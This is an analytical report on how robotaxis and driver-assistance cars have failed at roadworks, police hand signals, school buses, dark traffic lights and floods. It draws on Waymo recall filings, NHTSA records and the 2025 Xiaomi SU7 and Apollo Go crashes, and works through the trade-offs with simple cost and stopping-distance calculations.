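In July 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel exploited this caution by publishing instructions for placing a cone on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi (Fortune, 2023). The group targeted Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, to draw attention to a coming vote by the California Public Utilities Commission on letting both expand. KQED described one car that sat immobile with its side lights flashing orange. According to KION, the cars stayed stuck until a technician came to reset them.

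*Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023) reports the group's guess that the cone partly blocked the lidar, the laser sensor on the roof. Waymo told The Drive, in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, that the activists misunderstood how its vehicles work, and called the protest vandalism. It is therefore uncertain how the cone stopped the cars. A cone on a bonnet doesn't close a lane, and a human driver would recognise a prank, get out and remove it. The cars had no way to recognise the prank and treated an object in an impossible place as a reason to stop.

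Stopping was still a reasonable response, because a car that drove on could drop the cone in front of a cyclist. Templeton, commenting under Schneier's post, called stopping a feature of a technology built to be "ultra cautious" in its first years. But the car could not start moving again by itself. Mission Local, whose reporter watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street, wrote that company staff could arrive within ten minutes, which is a long wait for anyone stuck behind the car.

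### Wet concrete, August 2023

On 15 August 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside drove a short way into a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco, between Fillmore and Steiner Streets, and its front wheels sank into fresh concrete. Less than a week earlier, the commission had approved round-the-clock service for Cruise and Waymo.

Cones marked off the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block, according to Rachel Gordon, a spokeswoman for the city's public works department (Business Insider, *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete*, 2023). Cruise confirmed that one of its cars "drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete" (Mihalascu, *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*, 2023). The company said it had recovered the car and was in touch with the city. Autoblog (2023) reported no injuries,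 and Gordon said the city would have that stretch repaved at Cruise's expense.

Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car, thought it had mistaken the concrete for ordinary road. He may be right, since fresh concrete is flat and grey. But even without identifying the concrete, the car would have stayed out of it if it had understood the cones or the flaggers.

Cruise didn't say in its statement whether the software missed these cues, misread them or gave more weight to something else. There is some evidence for a failure of recognition. SFist (2023), summarising an investigation by The Intercept that November, reported that Cruise cars had trouble recognising orange cones at construction sites. Cruise also acknowledged in internal materials that its cars couldn't detect holes in the road and might drive into them, even when people were working in the holes. The Intercept's reporters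 had reviewed video of a Cruise car nearly entering a pit where several people were working.

Cruise estimated that with its small fleet a car would drive into such a hole once every several years. But if "several" means five, a fleet 60 times as large, driving the same way, would have one such accident a month. Cruise could not test this in 2023 because California suspended its driverless licence after company officials misrepresented details of an October collision in San Francisco, as Fortune (2024) reported.

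### What each mistake costs

A car that stops for no good reason mostly delays other people. A few days before the concrete accident, ten Cruise cars blocked a San Francisco street for about 20 minutes. Mihalascu attributes this to a poor wireless connection, which police blamed on the crowd at a music festival. Delays are more serious when an emergency vehicle is waiting. The city attorney, David Chiu, said the cars had interfered with first responders' life-saving work, and the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it wasn't her firefighters' job to "babysit" them (Hetzner, 2023).

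A software fault can also make a car stop. After its cars caused a traffic jam in Phoenix, Waymo said that a vehicle will sometimes stop if it determines that this is safest, "as happened here". Waymo also said it had identified the software that contributed to the incident and updated the fleet within 24 hours, according to the statement printed in Rose Law Group Reporter's *Waymo says software glitch caused a driverless traffic jam in Phoenix*.

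A car that drives into a closed lane usually does no harm, because the lane is often empty at that moment. But at worst it kills a worker, who may be on foot, facing away and relying on the cones.

A planner can't avoid both mistakes when it is unsure. Let p again be the system's confidence that the lane ahead is closed. Let S be the cost of stopping for a lane that turns out to be open, and E the cost of entering one that turns out to be closed. Stopping for a lane that really is closed counts as correct and costs nothing. The car should then stop whenever

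p × E > (1 − p) × S

which is the same as

p > S / (S + E)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Raising it makes the car stop less often but enter closures more often.

Suppose a car approaches 1,000 lanes with cones nearby, and each time the system estimates the probability p that the lane is closed as 0.1. If its estimates are accurate, 100 of these lanes are closed and 900 are open. The harm values below are invented, with a needless stop on a quiet street counted as 1.

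| | 25 mph street | 65 mph freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one needless stop (S) | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of one wrongful entry (E) | 20 | 135 |
| Threshold, S / (S + E) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Stop every time: 900 needless stops | 900 | 18,000 |
| Drive on every time: 100 wrongful entries | 2,000 | 13,500 |

On the street, stopping is cheaper. On the freeway, with exactly the same evidence about the lane, stopping dead is the more dangerous choice.

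Both mistakes are worse at 65 mph than at 25. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so it is about 6.8 times as high at 65 mph, and the example's penalty for driving in rises to match, from 20 to 135. The penalty for stopping rises more steeply, because the likely harm on a freeway is a crash from behind rather than a delay. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 100 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 450 feet from 65. Drivers also seldom expect stopped cars on a freeway, unlike on a city street.

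This does not justify driving through the cones, because the car could instead slow to 40 mph while it collects more evidence and looks for a gap in the next lane. Slowing might carry a penalty of 3 if the lane is open. If the lane is closed and the car still enters, the crash energy at 40 mph is about 38 per cent of that at 65, which reduces the penalty to about 51. Over the 1,000 approaches, the total is 900 × 3 + 100 × 51 = 7,800, well below either of the freeway figures in the table. On a street the car can simply stop, but on a freeway it is usually safer to slow down early and move over.

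The threshold depends heavily on the two penalties, which change from minute to minute. If a fire engine is waiting behind the car on the street, the penalty for a needless stop (S) might be 20 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. If a crew is probably working just past the cones on the freeway, the penalty for entering (E) might be 1,000. The threshold there would fall to about 0.02, and the car should stop even at the risk of being hit from behind. A planner with one fixed threshold for all roads will be wrong on some of them. In 2026 Waymo admitted that its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, as a planner would if it set S too high or E too low.

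Moving the threshold makes one mistake less common and the other more common. To reduce both, the system needs better evidence, so that fewer lanes end up at 0.1 and more end up close to 0 or 1.

### Which failures came back in 2025 and 2026

Self-driving cars have kept driving into places that crews had closed. In August 2025, a robotaxi from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. She climbed out unhurt. A shop owner said the site had barriers and warning signs, but Reuters could not establish how the car had got past them, according to TimesLIVE (2025).

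In the United States, regulators had known of such entries by Waymo cars since at least May 2024, when NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the document that opened the investigation, lists 17 crashes and no injuries. Waymo had reported the collisions under a standing federal order, but investigators learned of the entries into construction zones from public reports. Official crash data will tend to undercount this kind of failure because a car can enter and leave a work zone without hitting anything.

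NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 and cited two recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). One followed a collision with a utility pole. The other covered more than 1,200 vehicles and improved how they detect and avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. Unlike those barriers, a row of cones with car-sized gaps doesn't physically block the way, and nine months after the investigation ended, Waymo's cars were driving onto closed freeways.

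Needless stops have continued too. In 2026 a Waymo held up a busy road in Austin by stopping at a puddle that other cars drove through easily, according to Newswav. Many Waymo cars had also stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. The largest stoppage was in China, where at least 100 Apollo Go cars halted in traffic some time after the Chongqing accident. GDN Online cites local reports that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours, although police said the doors could be opened and that some people had hesitated to step out into heavy traffic.

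In November 2026 a Waymo in San Diego stopped on a light-rail crossing as the gates came down around it. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed through a gate, breaking it and the car's rear window (Mondo, *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*). Nobody was hurt. The transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there. Stopping on a railway line is about the worst thing a car can do, so breaking the gate to get clear was probably the right decision.

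None of these later reports describes another car driving away from its own roadside staff, as one did in Chandler, or sinking into fresh concrete. The accounts of the cone protest date from 2023, so they can't show how a current robotaxi would respond to a cone on its bonnet.

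## Police hand signals, school buses, dark traffic lights and flooded roads

Cones are one of several cues that suspend the ordinary rules of a road. A police officer's raised hand overrides a green light, and a school bus with flashing red lights means everybody on the street must wait. A traffic light without power makes its junction a four-way stop, and deep water closes a road even if no crew has marked it. Waymo's cars had trouble with all four in 2025 and 2026. The company had to explain three of the failures in recall filings and the fourth to a state commission, so outsiders know more about the causes than they could learn from a bystander's video.

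### An officer's order to stop

According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the papers for recall 26E087 describe a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Vehicles on the cross street then briefly hid the officer. With nothing apparent in its way, the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that a large obstruction had concealed.

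A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same event. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) has the day blacked out, but the month and circumstances match, and it lists the location as Austin. An officer had directed a car on the cross street into the intersection. The Waymo, which had nobody at the wheel, slowed to yield but was still moving at 8 mph when the two vehicles collided at their front corners. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing.

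Waymo wrote in the crash report that the car stopped and then moved off once cross-traffic had cleared, as it would at an ordinary stop sign. The company did not mention a hidden officer, so the car may have stopped only for the traffic and never treated the officer's hand as an order. In November, however, Waymo said the car had followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer, The Straits Times reported. Both accounts come from Waymo, but the later one is the better guide to the cause because the company had investigated by then.

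### Why an order outlasts the gesture

A red light stays lit for as long as drivers must wait, but an officer may raise a palm for two seconds and then turn to face the other street. The drivers know they must still wait until the officer gestures for them to go, just as a queue at roadworks waits for a flagger to beckon it forward. An order to stop therefore has to remain in force when nobody is signalling, even if a truck hides the officer.

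Software can represent this with a stored value, which engineers call a latch. Let c(t) be the order in force at time t:

c(t) = hold, if the officer signals stop

c(t) = go, if the officer signals go

c(t) = c(t − 1), if the system detects no signal

The last line is the memory. Without it, the system has to choose an action from the current scene alone, and the same scene can call for different actions. Suppose a truck is passing and the road beyond looks clear. The right action depends on whether an officer, now hidden behind the truck, held the car ten seconds ago. More training on single images can't teach the system to tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in what happened earlier. A network that takes in the last few seconds of video does better, but only while the officer's gesture is still in that video. If the video covers five seconds and the truck takes eight to pass,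 the network loses the gesture before the road is visible again.

The system has to store the officer's order as well as the officer's position. It also has to store which approach the order applies to, since the same officer may stop traffic on one street while letting another go. Many perception modules keep tracking a hidden object for a while by estimating where it has moved. Even if this tracking is perfect, a car could avoid the officer and still drive into the intersection against the order.

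The hard part is deciding when the order lapses. Suppose that officers hold a street for 40 seconds on average and might release it at any moment. If the officer has been out of view for t seconds, the probability that the hold is still in force is

p = e^(−t/40)

After five seconds p is 0.88, so the car should wait. Under the penalties in the earlier city-street example, the car should stop whenever p is above 0.05, which means waiting about two minutes (40 × ln 20 ≈ 120 seconds). Few obstructions block the view for that long, and a driver would normally creep forward to see the officer again. The latch still needs an expiry, because without one the car would be stranded if the officer left.

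Storing an order also makes mistakes last longer. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A system that reacts only to the current gesture would obey for a moment, but one that stores the order would keep obeying until it detected a contrary signal or the order expired.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the late paperwork partly to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The published accounts of the recall don't describe how the update works, so it is unknown whether Waymo added a latch, a longer video window or something else.

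### School buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On a road without a divider, traffic in both directions generally has to stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and folds the arm away. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped, or began to, but then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for a recall of 3,067 vehicles that December, Waymo explained why its cars had sometimes passed stopped school buses. Its software includes features meant to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the system sometimes determined that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way, in some cases past the school bus.

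The features were not new. The behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Some invented numbers show how a change to prediction can cause a failure of priorities. Let q be the system's estimate of the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, B the penalty for blocking one, and D the penalty for driving past a stopped school bus. The car moves off when

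q × B > D

With B = 30 and D = 10, the car moves when q is above one third. If the old prediction method usually put q at 0.1 beside a stopped bus, the left side was 3 and the car stayed put. If the new method put q at 0.5, the left side became 15 and the car drove on. The priorities were the same in both cases and had always been wrong, but the error didn't show under the old predictions.

Engineers could have fixed this by restoring the old predictions, but a later change to prediction might have exposed the error again. Waymo told NHTSA that it changed the priorities so that moving out of the way no longer ranks above staying put for a school bus. In the example, any D above 30 achieves this, because q can't exceed 1. In the filing, Waymo also mentioned other enhancements around school buses but didn't describe them.

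Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the whole fleet had the new software by 17 November. On 2 December, the company's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

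### What the school-bus remedy left out

The fault in the filing can't account for every case. Schools in Atlanta had recorded violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). By the time of the recall, Atlanta had counted six violations and Austin 19, about twice the number of citations that Waymo attributed to the fault. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

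Austin's schools kept counting illegal passes after the update, and their total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads on school-day mornings and afternoons. Atlanta made a similar request and advised its bus drivers to take extra care if they saw a Waymo near a stop, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week.

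The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has published a preliminary account of a different kind of failure that happened after the remedy. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus coming the other way just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

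Waymo's car had stopped correctly, but its software's confidence was low enough to trigger a request for help, and the car acted on a person's wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance to senators the following month that such guidance is only one more input and that the car stays in charge. A single "No" should not have outweighed the system's own evidence for the stop arms if that evidence was strong. If it was weak, the car needed better recognition, and the new priorities could not have helped.

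Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This makes the Waymo's conduct look less serious, but a system marketed as safer than human drivers should do better than the ones around it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said every affected car had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA wants to find out what caused these later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

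The fact that most of the violations came after the remedy doesn't prove that it failed to fix the fault it was meant to fix. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 because of media reports, and districts were watching closely from then on. The faulty software was also in wide use for only about two months, so even an unchanged rate of violations would soon have produced more cases after the fix than before it. But an unchanged rate would suggest that the fault Waymo repaired was a smaller part of the problem than its filing implied.

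Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the car.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The cars mostly did so. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

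In some cases, though, a car at a dark light asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo (2026) described the effects in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed around noon, and for some hours the cars crossed without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections until a reply came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

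Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Waymo said that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and that in over 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

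A backlog like this grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If λ is the number arriving per minute and μ the number that staff can answer, then after t minutes

unanswered requests = (λ − μ) × t

With 40 requests arriving and 30 answered each minute, 300 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front of the queue. A staff large enough for a normal day can quickly become too small in a blackout, because hundreds of cars send requests about the same problem at once. Templeton's estimate that a car would almost never end up without help assumed that failures were independent, but in this case they had a common cause.

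It is less clear that Waymo simply had too few remote assistants. It has about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Spread evenly over the six hours before the service stopped, the 7,000 crossings come to about 20 a minute. Even if every car had asked for help and every answer had taken a minute, 20 people could have coped. The peak was certainly higher than the average, and the staff had other cities to look after. But the rough numbers fit an explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* by Bryant Walker Smith, who also commented on the Chandler incident. Smith speculated that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and that this makes delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which staff free the cars matters.

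Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. This seems half right. Waymo could have stopped the service earlier, but its engineers had also written the rule that a car should wait in the road when its software was uncertain.

The waiting had serious consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The first case came well before the evening surge, at about 2:20 p.m., when firefighters at the burning substation had to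 move a Waymo that was blocking other crews.

### Telling the cars about the blackout

Asking for confirmation makes sense on an ordinary day, because driving through a working red light could kill someone. Suppose the system detects no lit lamp where its map shows a traffic light. The light may be out, or glare or a dirty lens may have kept the system from detecting a working one. If one light in 1,000 is out, and the system misses a working light once in 1,000 times, the two explanations are about equally likely.

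In a blackout that has put out 90 per cent of the lights, the same observation means something else. The probability that the light is really out is now

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9999

and there is almost nothing left to ask about. (The numbers are invented, but the effect is general.) Each car was treating its dark light as an isolated oddity when the company already had thousands of examples from the same afternoon.

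Waymo's main change was to give its cars this missing context. By the end of January it could mark a region as blacked out for the whole fleet, and a sudden rise in requests about dead lights now alerts its staff. At a city hearing in March, its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to SFCTA, Waymo also said at the hearing that it had set up a triage system for operational problems, but it would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would add capacity.

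The change also creates a risk, because police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the power cut. A car that crosses dark intersections more decisively, without human confirmation, has to be more reliable at noticing an officer who is stopping traffic on its street. San Francisco's firefighters also use hand signals when a driverless car gets in their way, and they contact the company only if the signals fail.

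### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places this in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down, and drove into it.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect floodwater. Waymo left the line for the cause blank. The system detected the water and reacted to it, so the failure was in its choice of response. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the planner gives a lot of weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, and so prefers to slow down.

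Slowing down is often a good compromise when a car is unsure whether cones close a lane, but it works much less well for deep water. A car starts to float when it displaces its own weight of water, so a two-tonne car with a floor area of nine square metres floats once the water reaches about 22 centimetres up its body (2 ÷ 9 = 0.22, if no water leaks in). Driving slowly doesn't change that depth, so it helps only if the car uses the extra time to stop or turn round.

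Depth is also hard to judge from a camera image, since a shallow puddle and a deep flood can have the same flat surface. That may be why Waymo wrote of "potentially" untraversable water, and why one of its cars in Austin made the opposite mistake and stopped for a puddle. If Waymo told its cars to stop for all standing water, they would make many more stops like that.

As an interim remedy, Waymo began on the day of the incident to use weather limits and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report.

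Narrowing the operational design domain works better for floods than for roadworks, because forecasts warn of heavy rain hours ahead and water collects in the same low places. A company can therefore keep its cars away without relying on their sensors. But the service then shuts down in some areas on wet days, including many when no road floods.

### Four failures compared

| Cue | What the car did | Where the failure lay | Kind of remedy | Time to reach the fleet |
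|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's order to stop | Stopped, then moved off while the officer was out of view | Misinterpreted: a lost view treated as a release | Probably new memory | 26 weeks from the crash |
| School bus | Stopped or slowed, then drove past | Outweighed by the aim of not blocking priority vehicles | New priorities | 8 weeks from the first known case |
| Dark traffic light | Stopped, then waited for an answer | Outweighed by caution after a correct reading | New context, which aids recognition | Within 6 weeks |
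| Flooded road | Slowed, then drove in | Outweighed, probably by the danger of stopping on a fast road | Narrower operational design domain | Same day |

According to Waymo, the car detected the cue in all four cases, so more labelled photographs of officers, buses, traffic lights or puddles would have done little to prevent the failures. This evidence is one-sided because the diagnoses are the company's own, and the January school-bus case shows that a recognition problem can remain after the car's priorities are corrected. In three of the four cases, the car first responded correctly but then misjudged when to start again, so tests that score only whether a car stops would have passed it.

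The quickest remedy gave up the most service, and the slowest required the software to keep track of something it could no longer observe. For the closed freeway lanes of autumn 2026, where the cars did not reliably stop in the first place, Waymo again chose a quick remedy that reduced service. Rivers compares it to the flood recall, in that the cars stay away until the company has a better answer.

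## Two crashes at roadworks in China in 2025

Unlike Waymo's driverless cars, cars with driver assistance have someone at the wheel who can, at least in principle, correct a mistake about a closed lane. In 2026, 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had driver-assistance systems, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. In March 2025, a car using such a system crashed at roadworks on a Chinese expressway at night, and the three people inside died. That August, a driverless taxi fell into a construction pit in a city street.

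### The Xiaomi SU7 near Tongling

On 29 March three university students were driving from Hubei province to Anhui province to sit an exam. Their car was a standard-version SU7, the first model from the electronics company Xiaomi. It was running Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which manages speed, lane changes and ramps on highways while the driver watches the road. Near the city of Tongling, a road crew had closed part of the expressway and put up barriers to send traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The SU7 hit a concrete barrier and caught fire.

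Xiaomi published data from the car on 1 April. The main entries, as given by Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, are:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA starts, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert for an obstacle ahead; NOA begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, steers 22 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
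| 22:44:26 | Steering 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

All of this comes from the manufacturer, which did not yet have access to the wreck, according to *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire* (Zhang, 2025). The car's owner, whose fiancée was one of those killed, told a newspaper he was sceptical of Xiaomi's account.

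The first alert about the road appears in the log at 22:44:24. The two earlier alerts concerned the driver's attention, and the second came more than seven minutes before the crash.

The SU7 also had automatic emergency braking, a separate function for when a collision is imminent. Xiaomi said it worked at speeds from 8 to 135 km/h and detected vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals. TechNode (2025) adds guardrails to this list and links the exclusions to the risk of false braking. The exclusions covered much of what crews use to close a lane, so at roadworks the car depended on NOA and the driver.

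### From the warning to the barrier

A car at 116 km/h covers 32.2 metres a second, and at 97 km/h it covers 26.9. If the SU7 slowed steadily between those speeds, it averaged 29.6. The log puts the impact two to four seconds after the obstacle alert, so the car travelled somewhere between 59 and 118 metres in that time. (The log gives times only to the second, so the true range could be wider.)

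A Chinese newspaper report, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) ("Three questions about the Xiaomi SU7 crash"), gives a distance of about 64 metres. A car moving at a constant 116 km/h covers that distance in two seconds, so the figure may have been calculated rather than measured.

The distance a car needs in order to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the time before full braking begins, and a the deceleration. Full braking on a dry road gives roughly 8 m/s². The table ignores any slowing by NOA before the driver brakes.

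| Response to the alert at 116 km/h | Distance to a standstill |
|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 65 m |
| Driver brakes fully after 1 second | 97 m |
| Driver brakes fully after 2.3 seconds | 139 m |
| Driver brakes fully after 10 seconds | 387 m |

TechNode reports that drivers take an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert, a figure it attributes to NHTSA. It also reports that Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 suggested giving drivers at least 10 seconds to take back control after a warning. The SU7's driver had two to four seconds before the impact.

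She took control about a second after the alert, faster than the average of 2.3 seconds. If the car had only 59 metres, it would still have hit the barrier at about 89 km/h with full braking from that moment, and at roughly 35 km/h even if a machine had braked fully at the instant of the alert. If it had 118 metres, she could have stopped before the barrier by braking fully after one second. Constant braking at 4.4 m/s² from the moment of the alert, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, would also have been enough. A driver who took the average 2.3 seconds would still have crashed, at about 65 km/h.

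So the published data don't show whether the crash was still avoidable when the alert came. Even in the longer case, the need to brake harder may be clearer in hindsight than it was to the driver, because a person who takes over late has to work out what is happening as well as operate the controls. Here the road ahead was closed, and the open route led into a carriageway that normally carries oncoming traffic. Following that route safely requires understanding the whole layout, which an alert about an obstacle doesn't convey.

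At this speed, the car travels another 32 metres for each second the driver takes to respond. A system that relies on a warning to bring the driver back therefore has to recognise a closure from farther away than one that brakes by itself. With the average response time, the difference is 74 metres. A system with a weak detector is therefore poorly suited to relying on a driver to take over, unless the driver is already watching the road.

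The strongest defence of driver assistance is that the driver is supposed to be watching the road. TechNode notes that every driver-assistance system then available in China required the driver's full attention, and that the driver could be held liable. An attentive driver doesn't need an alert from the car, because signs usually warn of roadworks in advance. On a US freeway laid out as FHWA recommends, a driver at 116 km/h would pass the first warning sign about 49 seconds before the change in the road. Xiaomi's published timeline does not cover the signs on the approach to this closure.

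A system that steers without trouble for 17 minutes gives its driver little reason to keep watching. Xiaomi's log contains a distraction alert and a hands-on alert from that period, but neither shows where the driver was looking when the roadworks came into view.

### The investigation and the recall

Authorities in Tongling set up a special investigation team, according to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. Almost six months later, Wu (2025) described the crash again in *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* but cited no finding from that team.

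On 19 September 2025, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced a recall of 116,887 standard-version SU7s. The regulator said that with NOA on, the cars had defects in recognising, warning about and handling certain extreme scenarios, which could raise the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly. Xiaomi would fix this with an over-the-air software update.

The regulator's wording is broad enough to cover a closure that the system missed, misread or gave too little weight. The regulator was also judging a whole model line, not the Tongling crash. The log records that the alert came late, but not why. The standard SU7 had no lidar, which TechNode describes as more precise and longer-ranged than cameras and radar in poor light. The published data do not show whether lidar would have changed the result, or whether the cameras had detected the barriers earlier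 but the software had not treated them as a closure.

Xiaomi later extended its emergency braking to more kinds of obstacle. The new-generation SU7 can detect water-filled barriers, cardboard boxes and tyres, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported.

### The robotaxi in the pit

A driverless Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a three-metre-deep pit in Chongqing. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* places the accident in the city's Yongchuan district on 6 August 2025, while a Shanghai Daily post reproduced by TimesLIVE gives 7 August. Witnesses said municipal workers had dug up the road and fenced it off with barricades and warning signs. Bystanders lowered a wooden ladder to the passenger, who was confused about how the car had ended up there.

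So was everyone else. It was unclear whether the car had struck the barrier before falling. Reuters confirmed the videos' location, but Baidu did not immediately answer its questions.

Baidu said publicly that safety was its top priority and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without a liability accident, presumably meaning one for which it was legally responsible. Like Waymo's crash totals, that figure mostly reflects ordinary driving. It doesn't show how many closed roads the cars had encountered, or what the car in this crash did when it reached the barricades.

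The cause is therefore still unknown. A gap in the fence, a barricade that somebody had moved, a failure to detect the barriers, or a planner that routed the car past them could each have put the car in the pit. To tell which happened, outsiders would need Baidu to release the car's log and investigators to release a plan of the site. China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in 2026 because of a different failure, the mass stoppage of Apollo Go cars on 31 March that year, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

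The two designs fail differently. In the SU7, a supervising driver could have noticed the closure before the software did, which is the main safety advantage of keeping a person at the wheel. But if she is relying on the software and it recognises the closure late, she has too little distance left to respond. A driverless car loses no distance to a handover and can start braking as soon as its software calculates that a hazard is likely enough. If the software never reaches that threshold, nobody on board is there to stop the car, because a robotaxi passenger has no duty to watch for roadworks.

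### What the regulators changed

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft safety standard for driver assistance on 17 September 2025, two days before the SU7 recall. Work on the standard had begun in January 2024, more than a year before the SU7 crash. But the ministry's drafting notes, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), list typical accidents among the sources of the track tests, and Wu points out that one test resembles the crash.

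In that test, a car with a navigation-based system such as NOA approaches a mock work zone. The system must recognise and respond to the equipment there, and the car must not hit anything. It may change lanes or brake, and it still passes if emergency braking prevents a collision at the last moment. Emergency braking that ignores cones and water-filled barriers, as the SU7's did in 2025, could not prevent the car from hitting them.

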